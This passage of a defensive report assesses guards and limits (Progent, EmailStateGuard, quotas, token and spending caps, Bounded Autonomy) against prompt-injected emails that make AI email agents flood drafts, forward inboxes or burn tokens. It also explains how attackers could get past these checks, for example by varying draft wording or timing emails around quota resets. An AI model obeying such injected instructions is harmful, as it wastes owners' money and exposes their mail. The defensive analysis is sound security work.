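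An attacker could try to influence those changes, so Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, to check whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones did not. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once. If a change adds any, someone must approve it, unless the developer has set the software to reject or accept all additions automatically.

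Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. One task is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent needs permission to read other emails and post to Slack, which the user grants. One of the other emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

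Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so Progent causes far fewer interruptions than requiring approval for every call.

The 26.67% in the email tests is much higher. One possible reason is that a quarter of those trials only tried to make the agent give its owner false information. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent controls tool calls but does not address attacks on the agent's text output. Without a defence, 95 of the 120 false-information attacks succeeded. If Progent stopped none of them, they would account for 95 of the 128 attacks that got past it, leaving 33 in the other 360 trials, or about 9%. This is a guess, because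 Wu and colleagues don't break down the defence results by scenario.

The rules can also be wrong. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and hostile text in a tool result may lead the update mechanism to loosen them. Requiring approval for added permissions addresses this loosening, provided the approver notices what they are agreeing to.

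How well Progent would stop a flood depends on the owner's request. If the owner asked for a summary, no rule allows drafting, so the first draft call fails. If the owner asked for a reply to Dana, a rule allows drafts addressed to Dana, and 1,000 of them would all pass. The rules that Shi and colleagues describe check the tool and argument values in each call, which stay the same when the agent repeats the call.

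#### EmailStateGuard

EmailStateGuard starts from the false claim in the attacker's email. The agent's model has no independent way to know the mailbox's condition unless a tool reports it, but the email service has records. The guard uses them in two checks before it lets an action through:

1. It looks up the mailbox's real condition over an authenticated connection, for example how many messages it holds or how much storage is in use. If the email's claim conflicts with the records, the guard blocks the action.
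2. If the claim is true, the guard checks whether the user's task allows the proposed tool, recipient and scope, and whether the action is a reasonable response. A full mailbox, for instance, doesn't justify sending its contents to a stranger as a backup.

The attack then failed in all 480 trials. By the team's formula, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.79%.

### How far the zero can be trusted

Wu and colleagues built EmailStateGuard to stop their own attack and tested it only on that attack. All the test emails relied on a false claim about the mailbox, which is what the first check looks for. An attacker who knew about the guard would give the agent another reason to write drafts, leaving the first check with nothing to look up. Such emails are less effective against unprotected agents, but some still succeed, as the older attacks showed.

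The second check could still block drafts that the owner never asked for. It is less certain to help when the owner did ask for replies, because drafting is then permitted, and checking that it is permitted doesn't require counting the drafts. The team's description of the check includes the "scope" of the operation, which could in principle cover the number of drafts, but the paper doesn't describe any counting.

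The appendix doesn't report separate defence results for the pollution scenario. Zero successful attacks in 480 trials means zero in the 120 pollution trials, for which the same formula gives an interval of 0 to 3.1%. A run that stopped at nine drafts would also have counted as a successful defence by the guard. The totals for AlignmentCheck and Progent don't show how many of the remaining successful attacks involved drafts.

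The paper also reports no tests of the defences on ordinary requests, so it gives no false-alarm rate. That is a serious omission, since software that blocked every action would also let no attacks through. Real mail services do send notices about full mailboxes and failed deliveries, and an owner may want the agent to deal with them. The guard can check storage over IMAP only if the mail server supports a particular extension, and it blocks high-impact actions when it can't confirm a claim. On a server without that extension, it might therefore block legitimate work unless the provider offers another way to check. Shi and colleagues did measure whether agents could still complete their tasks under Progent and report that usefulness stayed high, but they used general benchmarks rather than a working mailbox.

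### Guards that waste computation themselves

If a guard uses a language model, that model also reads the attacker's text. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that text planted in the material an agent reads can make such a guard reason for far longer than necessary. Across eight models, the guards produced 13 to 63 times their usual number of tokens. In tests with complete agent systems, the delay grew by a factor of up to 148, and one check took more than 12 minutes. When several agents shared a guard, harmless ones waited around two minutes for their turn.

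None of these tests involved email agents, so the costs here are estimates. A guard that normally writes 500 tokens per check costs one cent per check at the Opus 5.5 price used earlier. If it wrote 13 to 63 times as many tokens, each check would cost 13 to 63 cents. Over 25 steps, the owner would pay between $3.25 and $15.75 for the guard's output, compared with 99 cents for an unguarded run of 25 drafts. The attacker could exhaust the owner's tokens this way even if the guard blocked every draft.

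Cutting off a check after a fixed time limits the resources it uses, but the software must then allow or block the action without a result. Zhou and colleagues tried both options with a web-shopping agent and a 30-second limit. When the software allowed actions whose checks had timed out, the agent submitted a payment that the guard had not finished reviewing. When the software blocked them, it stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three of its ten tasks instead of the usual five. A more capable guard model didn't solve the problem either, because stronger models could reason for even longer.

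Fixed rules avoid this weakness. According to Nylas, checks on recipients, sending caps and tool permissions take less than a millisecond, and no wording in an email can change the result. Progent's rule matching also works this way, but the model that writes and updates its rules reads outside text and might be open to the same attack.

An email agent that uses a model as its guard can at least block the draft when the guard times out. Blocking does the owner little harm, since the agent can write the draft later, while allowing it could let a flood continue unchecked. The software should also end the run after the timeout, because an agent that keeps proposing drafts will trigger another slow check each time.

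## Limits on steps, drafts and tokens

A limit that software enforces still holds when the model follows the instructions in an attacker's email. If the software allows only two drafts, the agent can't create a third, even when it is following an instruction to write 1,000.

| Limit | What it counts | Where the software enforces it | What it mainly bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cap | Rounds of the agent loop in one run | In the agent loop | Cost, and clutter only loosely |
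| Draft quota | Drafts created per task or per day | Between the model and the email service | Clutter |
| Similarity check | Drafts that closely resemble earlier ones | In the same place, before the service stores the draft | Clutter |
| Token budget | Tokens used per task, user or day | Before each request to the model | Cost |
| Spending limit | Money charged to an account | At the model provider or a company's own gateway | Cost |

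As with approval for a stated number of drafts, the software has to do the counting, because the model may follow an attacker's instructions over a system prompt line such as "write no more than 12 drafts". Nylas recommends keeping the counter for sent emails in a separate store, so that the limit holds even when the model misbehaves.

### Steps and tool calls

An attacker can stay under a step cap by making the agent write several drafts in each round, so the software should also count tool calls. Zhang and colleagues tested a set of agent limits that covers both rounds and calls. Their medium setting allows five consecutive rounds with tool calls, three calls per round and 15 calls in total, so a run could create at most 15 drafts.

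Neither count carries over to the next run. If the agent starts whenever a message arrives, the attacker can get another 15 drafts by sending another email, and 20 emails would produce up to 300 drafts.

### Draft quotas

A draft quota directly limits how many drafts clutter the mailbox. For an agent that answers mail, it makes sense to set the quota per incoming email, because one email rarely needs more than one reply.

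Nylas describes a safeguard against duplicate replies that developers could adapt to limit drafts. Its interface can deliver the same "new message" notification twice, which might make an agent answer twice. To prevent this, the agent software derives a key from the incoming message's ID and the type of action, and sends the key with the reply. If the software repeats the request, Nylas returns the first result instead of sending a second email. If the key is the same but the text differs, Nylas returns an error. The feature covers sending, but agent software could apply the same rule to drafts, so that an email telling the agent to write 1,000 drafts would produce only one.

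A per-email quota still allows one draft for every email the attacker sends, so the mailbox needs a daily quota too. The software must store the daily draft count outside the run, or the count will start from zero each time. If the daily quota resets at midnight, an attacker can still trigger two days' worth of drafts within a few minutes by timing emails to arrive just before and just after the reset.

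Simultaneous runs can also break a quota. Suppose the limit is 30 drafts and the agent has created 29. If two runs check the counter at the same moment, each creates another draft, and the mailbox ends up with 31. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested the same fault with agents that shared a spending budget. With an unprotected counter, the agents overspent in all 30 trials. They overspent in none of 30 trials when a lock made each agent wait until the previous one had updated the counter. Four lines of Python were enough to keep a single agent within its budget.

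A draft quota saves money only if the run ends when the quota is reached. Otherwise, the model could keep using tokens to propose drafts that the software rejects. The quota also doesn't count drafts that a script creates with the mailbox credentials, unless the script has to go through the same counter.

### Near-identical drafts

The software can also compare each new draft with the earlier ones and block it if it is too similar to any of them. A simple method is to split every draft into overlapping runs of three words, then divide the number of runs two drafts share by the number of distinct runs across the two. For example, two 50-word drafts with no repeated phrases might differ only by one word in the middle. Each has 48 runs, and the changed word affects three of them, so the drafts share 45 of 51 distinct runs and are 88% alike. A threshold of 80% would block the second draft.

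The attacker can get past a check for repeated drafts by ordering a different text each time, which a language model can easily write. Zhang and colleagues used a similar trick in their attacks on tool-using agents, where a malicious tool changed the form and length of its padding at every turn to avoid checks for repeated text. A lower similarity threshold catches more variations but also blocks more legitimate drafts, such as 12 meeting confirmations that differ only in the name and time.

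The check is therefore more useful alongside a quota than in place of one. Five near-identical drafts in a minute are a good reason to pause the agent and ask the owner, even if the quota allows 25 more.

### Token budgets

A token budget limits the total number of tokens the model reads and writes. Before each request, the software can count the input tokens but not the output tokens, so to stay within the limit it must reserve enough for the longest answer it allows. It blocks the request if the remaining budget can't cover both, and otherwise returns any unused tokens to the budget after the model answers.

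The drawback of reserving tokens is that other tasks can't use them. Khan's default estimator reserved four to six times what was actually used. A version that learned from earlier calls lowered the median to 2.11 times. Asking the provider for an exact token count brought the reservation close to actual use but added one to two seconds to each call. Khan also warns that some reasoning models generate hidden tokens beyond the maximum output the software sets, so a reservation may be too small for them.

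Token budgets limit mailbox clutter poorly because the number of tokens per draft varies so much. In the worked example from the cost calculation, one million input tokens are enough for 67 drafts if the agent writes one per step, or 240 if it writes ten per step. Creating drafts with a script takes about 11,000 tokens, however many there are.

An alarm for sudden growth in the context would do even less. In Zhang and colleagues' replays of 41 recorded attacks, with one version of their limits, such an alarm was the first to trigger in 40. Those attacks padded the tool results heavily. At the medium setting, the alarm triggers when a step adds more than 10,000 tokens, or when it adds more than 2,000 tokens and more than three times the length of the first request. The draft flood in the worked example starts with a context of 5,000 tokens and adds 300 per step, or 3,000 if it writes drafts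 in batches of ten, so it never triggers the alarm.

### Spending limits, alerts and balances that refill

A spending limit applies to the whole account or to part of it, so it counts every run, including those that a timer or a new email starts. It is the last defence if the agent software's own counters fail. But an owner who has set an amount in the billing settings may not have set a limit at all:

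| Setting | What happens at $100 | Does the flood stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The provider notifies someone | Only if that person acts |
| Hard limit | The provider rejects further requests | Yes, until the limit resets or someone raises it |
| Automatic top-up | The provider charges the card and refills the balance | No |

OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which leave traffic running, from hard limits, which make requests fail once a project or organisation reaches a chosen amount. Recorded spending can slightly exceed that amount because enforcement takes a moment. Older advice may be misleading. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes earlier documentation under which a project's monthly budget only triggered alerts and requests continued.

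Whoever receives an alert also needs a way to stop the agent quickly. Nylas recommends a switch that anyone on the team can use without changing the code, and says it can stop sending in under ten seconds. In this design, the agent keeps reading mail while the switch is on. To stop draft flooding, the switch would also have to block drafting and calls to the model.

Automatic top-up removes the limit that a prepaid balance puts on spending. Anthropic lets the owner of a Team plan choose the balance that triggers a top-up, and offers a separate monthly spend limit. If a $20 balance refills by $20 whenever it falls to $5, the uncached flood of 1,000 drafts, which costs $624, would trigger 31 refills. A monthly spend limit of $100 would stop the flood after five refills.

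An attacker can use up a monthly spending limit in one day. Anthropic also offers a gateway that can set daily or weekly caps for each developer. The gateway is software that a company runs between its developers and the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits*, it checks the caps on every request, but by default it lets requests through if it can't reach the database where the caps are stored. A company that would rather block requests than risk unmetered spending has to change that setting.

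Providers' rate limits are no substitute for these limits, because they restrict the speed of token use and refill continuously. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a limit of two million input tokens a minute for new standard customers on Claude Opus 5.5. At one step every five seconds, a flood without caching would reach that rate after about 540 drafts and then slow down. Cached input doesn't count towards the limit, so a flood with caching would never reach it.

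### Forcepoint's simulation

In 2026, Forcepoint published a small demonstration of such limits. According to SC Media, Forcepoint gave a research agent a poisoned source that kept suggesting further topics to look up. Without limits on calls or depth, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. Forcepoint then added a call budget, a limit on how many levels of subtopics the agent could follow, and a circuit breaker, which stops a run when tasks multiply too quickly. With these limits, the agent made one call at a cost of $0.02.

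The tool was simulated, and the $10 is the product of two numbers Forcepoint chose, a ceiling of 500 calls and a price of two cents per call. With a higher ceiling, the unprotected agent could have spent more. The comparison adds all three controls at once, so it doesn't separate their effects, and SC Media doesn't report whether the protected agent still produced a useful answer after its single call. The simulation illustrates how a circuit breaker works but can't be used to estimate savings on a real email agent.

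### Bounded Autonomy

The most complete set of limits comes from Chen and colleagues, whose proposal for a shared allowance for retries is one part of a larger system called Bounded Autonomy. In it, the operator's own software controls the plan and the budget, and the agent decides only how to carry out each part. The system has four elements:

1. **A fixed task plan.** Before the agent starts, the software divides the task into subtasks and records their order, the tools each may use and the conditions for completion. The agent can't add subtasks. The software checks the business records, such as an order database, to decide whether a subtask is complete, and ignores the agent's own claims.
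2. **A one-time token allowance for each subtask.** The software estimates the need from records of normal runs, makes sure the allowance covers at least the first request, and adds 2%. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask brings no new tokens.
3. **A gateway for every call.** It reserves the largest possible cost before a model call, records the actual cost afterwards and returns the difference. A request with 5,000 input tokens and a maximum answer of 16,000 reserves 21,000. If the model writes 250 tokens, the gateway charges 5,250 and returns 15,750.
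4. **A recovery pool that cannot be reset.** The software sets aside 10% of the total budget for interrupted subtasks. All of them share this pool and a maximum of three recovery attempts per run.

The gateway tracks tokens so that those used, reserved and still available always add up to the total cap. No call can use more tokens than were reserved for it, so total use can't exceed the cap. When a subtask ends, the software replaces the subtask's conversation history with a short record of the facts that later subtasks need, which slows the growth of the context.

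Chen and colleagues evaluated the system on 127 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to deal with airline, retail, telecom and banking requests, plus a few mock tasks. They compared it with an agent that had the same task plan but none of the budgets, using Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the models. One attack repeatedly added 128 kilobytes of useless text to the context, another inflated a single tool result, and the third returned false timeouts that told the agent to try again. These are the average tokens per task under the strongest version of each:

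| Attack | Model | Without the defence | With the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless text added four times | Qwen | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% |
| | DeepSeek | about 221,000 | about 189,000 | about 14% |
| One tool result inflated by 512 kilobytes | Qwen | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% |
| | DeepSeek | about 720,000 | about 186,000 | about 74% |
| Four false timeouts | Qwen | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% |
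| | DeepSeek | about 180,000 | about 165,000 | about 8% |

The saving against false timeouts was small because Qwen already used 179,400 tokens per task without any attack. Four timeouts added only about 39,000, so even a perfect defence could have cut the total by no more than 18%.

The limits did little harm to normal work. Without an attack, Qwen completed 76% of tasks with or without the defence, DeepSeek completed 86% with it and 83% without it, and token use changed by less than 2%. Results under attack were mixed. When useless text was added four times, Qwen's success rate was 43% with the defence and 57% without it, so some of the token savings came from abandoned tasks. With four false timeouts, the success rate was slightly higher with the defence, at 48% compared with 43% without it.

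Much of the remaining success depended on the recovery pool. Averaged over all strengths of each attack, Qwen completed between 55% and 64% of tasks with recovery but only 21% to 31% without it, so a budget that simply ends the run would have left most users' tasks unfinished.

The guarantee assumes that the controlling software and the gateway are secure, and that the agent has no other route to the model or the tools. It also assumes that the provider counts tokens correctly and respects the maximum answer length. The operator must know the types of task in advance, collect normal runs for each, and have trustworthy records that show when a subtask is complete. An order system can confirm a refund, but a mailbox can confirm only that a draft exists, not that it is the reply the owner wanted.

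Chen and colleagues did not test email agents or draft floods. Their undefended agent had no token budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much a token cap alone would have achieved. For draft flooding, the fixed plan might help most, because a subtask such as "summarise this email" would have no access to the draft tool. Where drafting is allowed, the token allowance would limit the tokens a flood could use, but the number of drafts would still depend on how many tokens each one took. The experiments allowed up to 400 tool calls per run, far too many to serve as a draft quota. The gateway also checks for repeated identical calls, which might catch a flood of identical drafts but probably not one with varied wording.

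### A design for 20 emails a day

An agent that drafts replies to about 20 emails a day needs much less machinery. Suppose it runs on Claude Opus 5.5 without caching and starts once for each incoming email. It fetches the message, writes the reply and reports that the draft is ready. With contexts of 4,500, 5,000 and 5,300 tokens and 350 tokens of output, each email takes 15,150 tokens and costs 6.6 cents. The owner could set these limits:

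| Limit | Normal use | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts per incoming email | 1 | 2 |
| Drafts per day | 20 | 30 |
| Output tokens per answer | up to 250 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per incoming email | 15,150 | 40,000 |
| Tokens per day | 303,000 | 600,000 |
| Spending per month | about $40 | $100 |

The second draft per email allows for a correction, and the larger token budget for long messages. A run ends when it reaches the draft quota or a token budget. When the daily draft quota is used up, the software holds new emails until the next day instead of starting runs that can't produce a draft.

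With these limits in place, if an attacker sends one email that orders 1,000 drafts, the agent writes two, and the software blocks the third and ends the run. The owner has two drafts to delete and has spent 9.8 cents, compared with up to $624 for the full flood.

The limit on each answer matters because output costs five times as much as input. Without it, the model could write 100 drafts of 250 tokens in a single answer and stay within the run's 40,000-token limit. The software would still let only two drafts through, but the owner would pay about 54 cents.

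Fifteen such emails use up the daily draft quota, leave 30 false drafts and cost the owner about $1.46. If they arrive early in the morning, none of the day's 20 real correspondents gets a drafted reply. If the attacker repeats this daily and nobody notices, the folder holds 900 false drafts after a month, nearly as many as the original order called for.

The attacker could also try to raise the bill by making the agent write long answers that contain no drafts. If each step uses about 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the agent reaches its daily token budget after 100 steps, which cost roughly $4. The monthly spending limit caps the loss at $100, but an attack repeated every day would reach that limit on the 25th day and stop the agent until the next month.

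The owner can protect most of that service by splitting the daily quota, with 20 drafts for people they have written to before and 10 for strangers. The attacker's first five emails then use up the strangers' share, but the agent still answers known contacts. The token budget needs the same split, or emails from strangers could use it up for everyone. An attacker who has taken over a known contact's account could draw on the larger share, but a limit of four drafts per sender would stop them after two emails.

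### The cost of tight limits

This design fails when the owner asks for 200 personal invitations to an event, because the agent would write 30 and stop. The owner can approve a higher quota for that one task, but someone who has to do this every week may raise the limit permanently, which also raises it for floods.

Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed limit of five consecutive rounds with tool calls interrupted every job in a set of 60 legitimate jobs that needed 8 to 12 steps. When they changed the rule to account for context growth, it interrupted none of them. The new rule still contained their recorded attacks, but it might work poorly against draft flooding, because a flood's context grows as slowly as that of legitimate work.

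Another of their rules released money in stages. Each job started with a limit of $0.10, and the software raised it to $0.13 and then $0.16 only after checking that the agent had reached a milestone. The agent completed 22 of 24 jobs, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10, and the average cost rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. An email agent could use the same idea by counting the first draft reply to each waiting email as progress, though nobody has tested this. If the software also checked invitations against the guest list, the agent could finish all 200, but a second draft to the same guest would not raise the limit.

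A spending limit can also cause an outage if a flood uses up the budget, and when a whole company shares that budget, a flood in one person's mailbox can cut off everyone. Anthropic's standard entry tier limits each organisation to $500 a month. Once an organisation reaches that limit, its requests fail until the first of the next month unless Anthropic grants a higher one. According to Anthropic's gateway documentation, a single runaway group of agents can spend an organisation's entire commitment.

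Separate budgets limit how far an outage spreads. A budget per task stops the flood without blocking the owner's next request. A budget per sender keeps one attacker from using up everyone else's share, but attackers can easily create new email addresses, so unknown senders also need a shared limit. A budget per user keeps an attack on one person's agent from using up colleagues' budgets. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports that Forcepoint recommends separate budgets for access keys, users and teams.

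How well individual limits protect a shared budget depends on their size. According to OpenAI, a user can reach their own limit before a workspace's shared credits run out, but the shared credits can also run out first. If ten employees share $500 and each has a limit of $100, floods in five mailboxes can use up the $500 and stop all ten agents. With limits of $50, the same floods would stop only those five agents, but no employee could use more than $50 in a busy month, even if colleagues had used very little.
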